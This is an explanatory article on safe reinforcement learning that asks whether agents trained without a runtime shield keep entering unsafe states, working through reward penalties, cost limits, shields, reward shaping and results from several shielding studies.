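# Does a reinforcement learning agent without a shield keep reaching unsafe states after training?

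## Agents, unsafe states and shields

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. A shield is a separate component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions at run time. Researchers who build shields usually also train the same agent without one for comparison, and that agent often, though not always, keeps reaching unsafe states after training. The reasons vary by case. The reward may make a risky action the best choice, learning may be unfinished or unstable, the agent may lack the information that would reveal the danger, or the danger may be so rare that the agent hardly encountered it in training.

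*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for simulated delivery drones without a shield. In one demonstration, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions with buildings and a second drone. In another, it settled on the shortest and narrowest route to the customer, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. A simplified version of the second task is enough to introduce the field's vocabulary.

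### A drone on a windy grid

A drone has to deliver a parcel in a city whose map is divided into square cells. Some cells hold buildings, one holds the customer, and the drone starts in a corner. On each move it can head north, east, south or west, but wind sometimes pushes it into the wrong cell. On the grid that Könighofer and colleagues use, a drone heading north from cell 4A reaches 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, which holds a building.

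This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five parts: a set of states (here, the drone's possible positions), a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

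A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes. For a small grid, the policy can be a table with one line per cell, while in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Many policies give each action a probability, such as 90% for north and 10% for east. This example makes the generous assumption that the drone always observes its exact cell. Under partial observability, the agent's observations are not enough to determine which state it is in.

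Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return. The return of one flight is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and "expected" means averaged over the wind and any random choices in the policy.

Suppose the designers give a reward of 1 for a delivery and −1 for a crash, which ends the flight, and set γ to 0.95. A short route takes six moves, and on the third there is a 5% chance that the wind blows the drone into a building. A long route takes twelve moves and avoids all obstacles. The long route is worth 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. The short route is worth 0.95 × 0.95⁵ for the likely delivery, minus 0.05 × 0.95² for the possible crash, or about 0.69. A drone that learned this task perfectly would therefore take the short route and crash on one flight in twenty.

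An unsafe state is a situation the designers have declared off limits, in this case any cell with a building. A violation is one entry into an unsafe state. Both definitions deliberately leave out the reward, so a crash is a violation whether the agent loses 1 point, 1,000 points or none. Penalties do vary that much in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses one task in which an agent loses 1,000 points for hitting a trap and another in which a collision only ends the episode (one attempt at the task). The agents in that paper can commit at most one violation per episode, so the number of violations is also the number of episodes that contained a violation.

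At the start of training, the agent knows nothing about the wind or how good any route is. It has to explore, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, before it can exploit what it has learned. A drone that learns from reward alone gets no sign that buildings are bad until it hits one, so early crashes are expected. Alshiekh and colleagues note that avoiding them altogether takes knowledge from outside the learning process. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a penalty for crashing does not guarantee safety during exploitation either, when the agent makes the best decisions its current knowledge allows.

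### Three ways to make the agent safer

Carr et al. and Könighofer et al. both sort safe reinforcement learning methods into three groups: changing the reward, adding a separate cost, and blocking unsafe actions.

The simplest approach is to change the reward. Raising the penalty for a crash from 1 to 4 lowers the value of the short route from 0.69 to about 0.55, just below that of the long one, so the best policy now takes the long route. Designers can also add hints, such as a small reward for each move that brings the drone nearer to the customer. People call both changes reward shaping, although strictly the term covers only changes that leave the best policy the same, which the higher penalty does not. With either change, the drone can still fly past the building, and it will if learning goes badly.

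The second family leaves the reward unchanged and tracks harm separately. Each crash adds 1 to a cost, and the agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected cost under a limit. *ProSh* (2025) uses this setting under its usual name, the constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the limit is 0.03 crashes per flight. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.05, which exceeds the limit. A policy that takes the short route on 60% of flights and the long one on the rest has an expected cost of exactly 0.03, and it earns a higher return than always taking the long route. This policy satisfies the limit but still crashes on three flights in a hundred, because the limit applies only to the average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists limits on the probability of harm and limits that apply to each state, which are different requirements.

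Shields are the third family. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

On the example grid, a strict shield would block the move past the building, because the wind could turn it into a crash. The drone would have to take the long route from its first training flight, whatever the reward favoured. The shield's designers need a model of the environment to compute the safe region in advance. This region is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid unsafe states for ever. Blocking only the final move before an unsafe state would often be too late. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

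A shield can also tolerate some risk. In the windy demonstration of Könighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the team tried shields that accepted a crash risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps. The zero-risk shield sent the drone all the way around the building, which reduced its reward. The two looser shields let it fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls. Drones with the looser shields learned faster and earned more reward than the drone with no shield, even though the unshielded drone could have taken the same routes. The reward alone therefore probably does not explain the unshielded drone's result, and something probably went wrong in its learning too.

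To avoid unsafe states, an agent trained with a penalty or a cost limit relies on what its policy learned in training (learned safety), while a shielded agent relies on a mechanism outside the policy (enforced safety). An agent is unshielded if every action it chooses takes effect, even if it was trained with a very large crash penalty.

### Where shields came from

The idea of a shield predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to prove correct. A shield is a small component that watches the design's inputs and outputs and corrects wrong outputs immediately, but only when necessary and as little as possible. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be complex, with sensors and timing rules for different times of day, while the shield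 enforces a few properties, such as that the two roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Some earlier enforcement methods halted a program at the first violation, which would not work for a traffic light because it must always show a signal. Engineers could also certify the small shield instead of the large controller.

A trained neural network is also hard to prove correct, so Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in a 2017 paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. They placed shields before or after the agent and tested them on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and a hot-water tank controller. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of its run. The researchers also warn that a shield placed after the agent must stay on once learning ends, because nothing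 guarantees that the final policy has stopped choosing unsafe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently developing similar ideas, and place shielding within supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller can disable certain actions of a lower-level one. More recent work addresses the need for an accurate model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both deal with environments whose probabilities the system must learn as it goes. According to the second paper, cautious exploration reduces accidents in training but may keep the agent from discovering a faster or even safer route.

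### What "after training" can mean

A count of violations "after training" can be any of three measurements, and the same neural network can score very differently on each.

Some experiments measure safety in the last stretch of training, while the agent is still learning and exploring. A crash at that point may come from a random exploratory move that the agent would never make once deployed. The policy also changes from episode to episode, so the count covers many policies, and further training might have lowered it. The car crashes in Alshiekh and colleagues happened under these conditions, with the agent still choosing actions at random but favouring those it rated higher. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) also reports violations during training. Its unshielded agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a penalty of −1 for falling in.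 The agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. This is good evidence that an agent can score reasonably well while still committing violations, but weaker evidence about what the finished policy would do.

Alternatively, the experimenters freeze the policy but still draw its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned. Violations then show how much probability the policy still gives to bad actions. Even small probabilities add up over repeated choices. If the drone passes ten cells beside a wall, and the policy gives a 1% probability to moving into the wall at each one, the chance of a crash on that flight is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

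They may instead freeze the policy and have it always take its top-rated action. The same drone's crash rate then falls from nearly 10% to zero without any further learning, apart from crashes caused by wind. Any remaining violations mean either that the preferred route carries a risk, like the short route past the building, or that the policy rates the wrong action highest in some state. In the latter case, always taking the top-rated action can even increase crashes. A policy that gives 51% probability to flying into the wall and 49% to flying into open air crashes about half the time when it picks actions at random according to those probabilities, but every time when it takes the top-rated action.

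Common software makes it easy to switch between these modes. In TF-Agents, a widely used library, each agent has one policy for deployment and evaluation and another, usually partly random, for collecting training data, according to TensorFlow's *tf_agents.policies.TFPolicy*. TensorFlow's *Policies*, a tutorial for the same library, shows how a short wrapper can make a policy that draws its actions at random always take the most probable one. Carr and colleagues built their agents with this library and report violations "during" and "after" learning, but they do not define "after", so their count of violations after learning could come from a policy that still drew its actions at random or from one that always took the most probable action.

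## How often trained agents without a shield still violate safety

Trained agents without a shield commit violations in roughly 0% to 99% of episodes, and the rate varies widely between tasks even with the same learning algorithm. In the most direct comparison, Carr and colleagues trained agents with and without a shield on the same tasks and counted violations during and after learning.

### Six tasks and five algorithms

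The tasks take place on small grids, and the agent never has full information. In Refuel, a rover gets only noisy readings of its position and battery. In Obstacle, the agent can tell whether it is standing on a trap or the exit, and nothing else. The appendix by Carr and colleagues gives these rewards:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success | Outcome to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | +10 for the rock, +10 for delivery | −10 for a dangerous rock |
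| Refuel | Cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | +10 | No penalty, but the episode ends |
| Evade | Reach a door while a faster robot gives chase | +10 | No penalty listed |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Obstacle | Find the way out of a maze of traps | +1,000 | −1,000 |

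The agent also lost 1 point per step in Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, or 350 in Evade.

The team used five deep reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE runs whole episodes, then makes the actions it took more or less likely depending on the return that followed. DQN and its variant DDQN estimate each action's return and favour the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly but limits the size of each change, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choice of actions varied. The team trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the other four for 100,000 steps.

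The shield came from a partial model of each grid, which listed the possible moves but not their probabilities. It kept track of every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. Computing it took from 2 seconds for Obstacle (37 states) to 167 seconds for Avoid (5,976 states).

Averaged over the six tasks, REINFORCE agents without a shield committed 3,153 safety violations during learning and 1,023 afterward, while agents with a shield committed none in either period.

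The caption describes these numbers as violations "per episode", which cannot be literally true because an agent can commit at most one per episode. It also mentions 5,000 episodes, but it is unclear whether each count covers that many. The most natural reading is that the agents trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 5,000. In that case, 63% of episodes contained a violation during training and 20% did afterwards, a drop of about two thirds.

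Both counts could also come from the same 5,000 episodes, with learning ending partway through. The 3,153 violations during learning would then span at least 3,153 episodes. That would leave at most 1,847 episodes after learning, with a violation rate of at least 55%. Under either interpretation, the trained agents are still far from safe.

It is less clear whether a better-trained agent would have done the same. Carr and colleagues took their settings from the examples in the TF-Agents documentation and used the same ones for every task, because tuning every combination was beyond the scope of their work. They tried other network sizes and learning rates only on Refuel and Obstacle. REINFORCE ran with a learning rate of 0.03, 30 times the usual default for the optimiser they used, and did not always converge. Some of the 1,023 violations may therefore come from agents that finished training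 without learning the task.

The violation counts also cover only REINFORCE. For the other four algorithms, the paper gives reward curves and a general statement that the same observations hold.

### In how many of the six tasks?

An average of 1,023 violations over six tasks makes 6,138 in total. If each task had 5,000 episodes after learning, one task could not account for all of them, so violations continued in at least two tasks, and possibly only two. If learning and testing shared the same 5,000 episodes, each task could contribute at most 1,847 violations, so they continued in at least four.

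The table therefore supports "in most environments" only if we read its caption in the less natural way. Carr and colleagues make the weaker claim that a trained agent without a shield "still behaves unsafe sometimes".

The reward curves for the individual tasks provide a little evidence. The clearest case is Avoid, where the agent seems to have stopped committing violations altogether. It settled in the left corner of the grid, out of the robots' reach. Its average reward was −100, exactly the penalty for waiting 100 steps, while the best possible result was 991. Each point on the curve averages ten test episodes before smoothing, so if a robot had caught the agent in just one of the ten, that point would have dropped to about −190. The agent is safe but doesn't reach the goal, and a count of violations alone would rank it equal to a shielded agent that does.

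In Obstacle and Intercept, the average reward can reveal the violation rate, provided every episode ends in either success or failure. If the average reward is R and the average episode lasts n steps, the share of episodes that end in failure is

(1,000 − n − R) / 2,000

An average reward of 580 over episodes of 20 steps, for example, would mean that the agent fails one time in five. This calculation doesn't hold if some episodes run out of time. In Intercept, the agent must keep the robot from escaping, so failing the task is nearly the same as violating safety. Carr and colleagues call the performance of several unshielded algorithms on Intercept problematic, which probably means that the robot often escaped.

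The curves for Refuel and Evade provide almost no information about safety. In Refuel, a rover that crashes, one that runs out of energy and one that is still driving when time runs out all earn 0. In Evade, an agent that moves at random reaches the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so low rewards are normal even for agents that never collide. The trained agents earned similar rewards with and without the shield. The paper's explanation is that the shield mostly blocked moves with a very low probability of collision, so an unshielded agent could make those moves and rarely collide. Violations in Evade may therefore have continued at a low rate.

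Refuel provides one direct example of a trained agent taking a forbidden risk. In an additional experiment, Carr and colleagues shortened the episodes, which left the rover little time to go back and recharge. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and reached the goal in under 13 steps in many episodes, but not all. The shielded rover turned back to recharge and never reached the goal in time.

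The Rocks result is ambiguous in a different way, because several kinds of behaviour could produce an average reward of 10. The agent might always collect a valuable rock but never deliver it, or it might succeed fully in two thirds of episodes and pick up a dangerous rock in the rest.

Ten test episodes are also too few to detect rare violations. An agent that violates safety in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation.

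### Evidence from training runs

Several other comparisons count violations only during training and usually plot them as a running total. A high total may come entirely from early mistakes, so it matters more whether the line has flattened by the end.

The two-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues shows that an agent can become safe without a shield. Their unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, although it had many along the way. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained it with PPO on the software library's default settings and averaged the results over five runs. By the end, the unshielded agent earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, which had learned the task in a fraction of the time without any collisions.

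Their windy demonstration used the same algorithm and a similar reward, but the unshielded drone learned to take the short, narrow route between the buildings. The researchers plotted this learned route as well as the violations during training, so the risk remains after early exploration. They give no crash rate for the finished policy. If the wind blew towards a building in three cells along the route, a 5% chance of displacement per cell would lead to a crash on about 14% of flights. The real figure depends on how many such cells the drone passed.

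Pranger and Könighofer also trained PPO agents on two small grids, again with five runs for each setting. One grid had a slippery path beside lava, and the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. On each move, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. Shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% kept the number of falls small.

On the other grid, an adversary patrolled a fixed route. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point if the adversary caught it and lost 0.01 points for each step. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. With a shield that assumed the worst possible behaviour from the adversary, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture.

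This is the opposite of the two-drone result, though both tasks involve a second moving object and both agents trained with PPO. Knowing that a task has a moving obstacle is evidently not enough to predict whether the agent will learn to avoid it. The layout, the length of training and the size of the rewards could all matter, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these explains the difference.

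Both grid results cover only the training period, so exploration may have caused some of the late falls and catches. This plausibly explains part of the lava result. It is less convincing for the patrol, where the low reward suggests that the agent had not found a good way past the adversary.

A more recent experiment shows how misleading a running total of violations can be. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the smaller of two maps, agents had a 30% chance at each step of repeating their previous move instead of making a new one. Over all of training, the best shielded agent committed 99% fewer violations than agents trained with a reward penalty or a cost limit.

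Yet every algorithm in that comparison, with or without a shield, had learned a nearly optimal policy by the end of training. A violation ended the episode without any reward, so the agents cannot have been committing many by then. Most of the difference in total violations must have built up earlier.

On the larger map, the unshielded PPO agent that chose one step at a time had few violations but never learned to reach its destination. Its low count, like that of the agent in the corner in Avoid, reflects failure at the task.

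### Tests with exploration switched off

The cleanest evidence comes from tests in which the agent stops exploring and always takes the action it rates highest. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, ran such tests on 24 slippery grids with pits. The grids came in three designs, with eight sizes of each:

- **Zigzag:** the direct route crosses slippery tiles next to pits, and the agent can weave around them.
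- **Slippery shortcuts:** the agent can save time by crossing slippery tiles, which become less treacherous further from the pits.
- **Walls:** walls and pits block the shortest routes, and there are fewer slippery tiles.

The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit and lost 0.5 for each step. Some grids also gave a bonus for intermediate goals. At first the agent took a random action 40% of the time, and this share shrank slightly after each episode, to about 2% after 30,000. After every 1,000 training episodes, the researchers turned off random actions and ran the current policy for 1,000 test episodes. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

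The shield brought little or no safety benefit in 14 of the 24 grids. In all the slippery shortcuts grids, unshielded agents did about as well as shielded ones on both reward and safety. The researchers suggest this is because the pits there lie further from the best routes. The three smallest zigzag grids and the three smallest wall grids also showed almost no difference.

The larger grids were harder. On the fourth-smallest zigzag grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. On the two largest zigzag grids and the largest wall grid, unshielded agents could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes, even with exploration turned off. On the largest wall grid, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes.

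An agent in these tests could earn a low reward by falling into a pit or by wandering, since a fall loses 100 points and so does wandering for the maximum of 200 steps. The researchers therefore also counted visits to pits, which declined as rewards improved. On the largest wall grid, the shield reduced these visits considerably.

The shields in this experiment were also imperfect. The system built them from the agent's own experience, so the agent had to fall into some pits before a shield could block the moves that led there. Tappler and colleagues expected the best policies on these grids to cause hardly any violations. The unshielded agents on the largest grids therefore violated safety mainly because they had not finished learning, and more training might have helped.

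*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the highest rates. The study also used Q-learning, with 100 repetitions, and penalised violations. It used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities directly from a model of the environment, to find how likely each final policy was to produce an unsafe episode. Unlike violation counts from a small number of test episodes, these probabilities do not depend on luck. They also exclude exploratory moves.

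In one environment, crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but has a small risk of entering an unsafe state at every step. The final policies of the unshielded agents had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. A risk of about 0.5% per step would produce that figure.

In another environment, gravity, the agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, each riskier than the last. It can leave early through one of two exits. Unshielded agents earned more reward than any of the shielded ones but ended 99.2% of episodes in an unsafe state, despite a strong penalty for doing so. Agents with a shield based on the true probabilities ended 4.5% of episodes that way. The difference between shielded and unshielded agents was smaller in the other three environments.

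The 40.1% and 99.2% rates come from environments that researchers designed to test shields, so neither is typical of reinforcement learning. They designed crossroads specifically to show a risk that arises long after the decision that caused it. Most tasks in this literature have a similar bias, because a grid where the best route stays far from danger is not an interesting demonstration. The results show that a trained policy can still be frequently unsafe, but averaging them would not give a general failure rate.

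The table below lists the main results for agents without a shield.

| Study | Task | Meaning of "after training" | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carr and colleagues | Six grid tasks, REINFORCE | Not defined | 1,023 on average, or 20% if out of 5,000 episodes |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Two drones | Late training | Agent learns to avoid collisions; no rate given |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Windy city | Route learned by the end of training | Relatively high crash risk; no rate given |
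| Pranger and Könighofer | Slippery path beside lava | Training only | Falls continue throughout |
| Pranger and Könighofer | Patrolling adversary | Training only | Catches rise steadily |
| Ascari and colleagues | Smaller city map | Training only | Probably few by the end, given nearly optimal policies |
| Tappler and colleagues | Slippery shortcuts; smallest zigzag and wall grids | Exploration off | About the same as with a shield |
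| Tappler and colleagues | Largest wall grid | Exploration off for reward tests | Considerably more than with a shield |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Crossroads | Final policy, calculated from the model | 40.1% of episodes |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Gravity | Final policy, calculated from the model | 99.2% of episodes |

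## When the reward makes the unsafe choice the best one

Some trained agents keep entering unsafe states because doing so is part of the policy with the highest expected return. These agents have successfully learned that policy, so more training or a better algorithm would only make them follow it more reliably.

### The price of a shortcut

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that adds g to its average return, before any penalty for crashing. The shortcut leads to a crash with probability p, the ordinary route never does, and each crash costs the agent a penalty C. The average cost of crashing is then pC per trip, so the shortcut is the better choice whenever

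pC < g

With g = 2 and p = 0.01, this holds for every penalty below 200. A penalty of 150, for example, reduces the average reward per trip by only 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2. A perfectly trained agent would therefore take the shortcut every time and keep crashing on about one trip in a hundred.

The crash rate stays at 1% as the penalty rises from 10 to 199, then drops to zero just above 200, where the ordinary route becomes the better one. The shortcut is the best choice at penalties of both 10 and 100, so designers who raise the penalty from one to the other will see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent has failed to learn from it.

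Rarer crashes require larger penalties. If the shortcut led to a crash once in a million trips, the penalty would have to exceed 2 million to make the agent avoid it.

Delay has a similar effect, because the agent discounts later rewards and penalties. Suppose the gain is immediate but the crash comes 50 steps later, and the discount factor is 0.95. The penalty is weighted at 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its full value, so the threshold rises from 200 to about 2,600. With a penalty of 1,000, the best policy would avoid the shortcut if the crash were immediate but take it if the crash were 50 steps away.

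This kind of trade-off may partly explain why the drone in the windy city kept to its short, narrow route. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the six-task study, Carr, Jansen and colleagues describe the same problem for cars. If a car's reward is a weighted sum of fuel consumption and crashes, the agent can trade safety for fuel savings. It may then keep violating safety even after its policy has stopped changing.

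In the 13-step episodes of the Refuel task that Carr and colleagues tried, a rover that turned back to recharge earned nothing. A rover that kept going earned 10 points if its uncertain movements went well and lost nothing if they did not. Continuing was therefore the best choice however low the chance of success, and the unshielded agent took that risk.

A penalty for an empty battery could have changed this. If pressing on succeeds with probability q, the penalty must exceed 10q/(1 − q) before turning back becomes the better choice. At a success rate of 80%, it must exceed 40 points, four times the reward for reaching the goal.

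The team also tried limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps, and the advantage of taking the risk shrank as episodes grew longer. Refuel has no penalty per step and no discounting, so a rover with plenty of time loses no reward by recharging. The same reward can make a safe policy or an unsafe one the best choice, depending only on the time limit.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that reward hints of a certain form never change which policies are best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. This might be the negative of the distance to the goal, so that closer states have higher potentials. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives an extra reward of

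F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem holds for any choice of potentials, and the proof is short. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, designers make this term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. In both cases, the return of every path from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so the order of the policies by expected return stays the same.

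So if the best policy takes the shortcut and crashes on 1% of trips, it will still do so after any amount of strict shaping. Designers cannot change this by using the potentials to penalize crashes. Suppose they give a crashed state a potential of −1,000 and every other state a potential of zero, with a discount factor of 0.95. Crashing then reduces the agent's reward by 950. But for every further step in the crashed state, the agent receives −950 + 1,000, or 50, and these rewards, discounted to the moment of the crash, add up to exactly 950 and cancel the penalty. If the crash ends the episode instead, the crashed state must have a potential of zero, so the shaping adds no penalty.

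An ordinary penalty has no such refund, which is why it can change the best policy.

Strict shaping can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that instead starts with estimates of how good its actions are, based on the potentials. Low potentials near a cliff might therefore prevent some early falls, but later experience can override their effect.

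Many hints used in practice do not have this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee. These rewards can change which policy is best, sometimes for the worse. For example, if an agent gets a bonus for every step towards the goal but no penalty for steps away from it, walking in circles can earn the most reward.

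Carr and colleagues tested hints on their six tasks. In most of them, the hint was a dense reward, one that arrives at nearly every step, based on the agent's distance from the target. In Intercept the distance was to the robot the agent had to catch, and in Rocks the reward also depended on how close a good rock was. The team trained agents on this reward and tested them on the original one. The hints sped up learning in the first 1,000 episodes but could harm final performance, and they seemed to encourage risky exploration in agents without a shield. A likely reason is that the distance to the target doesn't take into account the traps in between.

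The evidence for the added risk is fairly weak, because the comparison shows average reward over all the tasks, not the number of violations. The paper describes the hints only as functions of distance, so it is unclear whether they fitted Ng, Harada and Russell's formula. If they did, the hints did not change the best policy, and the poorer final results came from the learning process.

### How large a penalty has to be

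If a penalty of 100 is too small to deter the agent, designers can choose a larger one. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

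This is a serious objection to the idea that agents trained on reward alone are bound to keep some unsafe behaviour. It depends on four assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The agent starts inside the safe region.
- Once it leaves that region, it fails within some maximum number of steps, T, whatever it does.
- The rewards for the task are bounded.

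The proof compares leaving the safe region with staying in it. Let A be the most reward the agent could collect between leaving and failing. Since it pays the penalty after at most T steps, leaving is worth at most A − γᵀC. Let B be the least that the best safe policy can earn from any state in the region. Leaving is then always the worse choice if

C > (A − B) / γᵀ

The full formula also includes a small term for the reward on the step when the agent leaves. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.95. A penalty of about 8 is then enough if failure follows within 5 steps. The sufficient penalty rises to about 255 for 50 steps and about 600,000 for 200 steps. These are worst-case bounds, so a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

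Long delays are therefore the main difficulty. Massiani and colleagues suggest shortening them by penalising the earlier state when one hopeless state leads to another. For a car skidding towards a cliff, the penalty would come when braking can no longer save it, instead of at the impact.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses almost the same argument, but in its version the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives a penalty of C on every step forever. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same discount factor and a 50-step delay, C has to exceed about 12. A penalty of 12 per step adds up to 240 when discounted to the moment of failure, which is close to the single penalty of 255.

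The reward for the task matters as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues computed exact thresholds for the failure penalty in a simplified satellite task, where the satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite on its way to failure could not earn that point.

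They then gave the satellite a point whenever it was near the right distance, at any speed. The threshold rose to 111, because the satellite could now collect points while speeding past that distance before being lost. In a third version, the satellite lost points for high speeds and for using its thruster. Here the threshold was 136, because in some states staying safe lost more points than failing quickly.

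Refuel resembles the first version because the rover earns points only for reaching the goal. This kind of reward favours safety as long as the agent can finish the task safely, but the agent could not do that in 13 steps.

Another example from the paper shows that making the agent more patient does not always help. A robot on a shelf loses a point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains a point per second until it hits the floor and breaks. For an agent that values a reward one second away at 37% of an immediate one, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and about 295 if it lasts five. A more patient agent gives more weight to the impact, but also to the points it would lose on the long drive across the shelf, so beyond a certain level, extra patience raises the threshold again.

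The shortcut at the start of this section violates the first assumption, because chance decides whether the agent crashes, but it still has a finite threshold, g/p. A finite threshold also exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions, discounting and a completely safe alternative. These environments have only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Each unsafe one has a ratio of its extra reward over the best safe policy to its discounted probability of crashing, and the penalty only has to exceed the largest of these ratios. Massiani and colleagues also expect their result to extend to random environments, provided there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever happens by chance.

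### Where a large penalty stops helping

Sometimes every route carries a risk. Suppose a drone delivery is worth 10 points by the long route and 12 by the short one, and wind causes a crash on 0.1% of long trips and 1% of short ones. Under the best policy, the drone takes the short route if the crash penalty is below about 222 points, takes the long route if it is between that and 10,000, and never takes off if it is higher.

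In this situation, it is no longer clear what penalty is "large enough", because the designers have to decide how many deliveries are worth one crash. Massiani and colleagues say their definition of safety does not suit systems without a safe region, where they expect penalties to harm performance.

Penalties are also a poor way to aim for a particular level of risk. If designers in the original example accept a crash rate of 0.5%, the best policy within that limit takes the shortcut on half of all trips. But the optimal agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 200 and always takes the ordinary route if it is above 200. At exactly 200 the two routes are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the shortcut. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone do not suit tasks with a permitted level of risk. A cost limit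 at least lets designers set the target directly.

Even when a safe region exists, the designers rarely know the threshold. To calculate it, they need the time to failure and the lowest value of staying safe, both of which depend on where the safe region ends. Designers who knew all this could use it to build a shield.

They could guess high, but Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during learning. The agent in Avoid, which hid in a corner and lost 100 points per episode, may be an example. Reaching the goal earned at most 991 points and being caught lost 1,000, so leaving the corner was worthwhile only if the agent could already reach the goal on more than about 45% of attempts. An agent that had not yet learned to dodge the robots scored better by staying in the corner, but it could never learn to dodge them there.

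*ROSARL* (2023) describes the same dilemma: penalties that are too small can leave agents reaching unsafe states, while penalties that are too large slow down learning. The paper proposes a "Minmax penalty", the smallest penalty for which the best policies keep the probability of reaching unsafe states as low as possible, regardless of the task's rewards. Its size depends on how much control the agent has over the environment and on how far apart the states are. The agent estimates the penalty while learning the task, and agents trained this way learned safe policies in simulated continuous-control tasks. Designers don't have to guess the penalty, but the method always puts safety ahead of the task, which is questionable when every useful action carries some risk.

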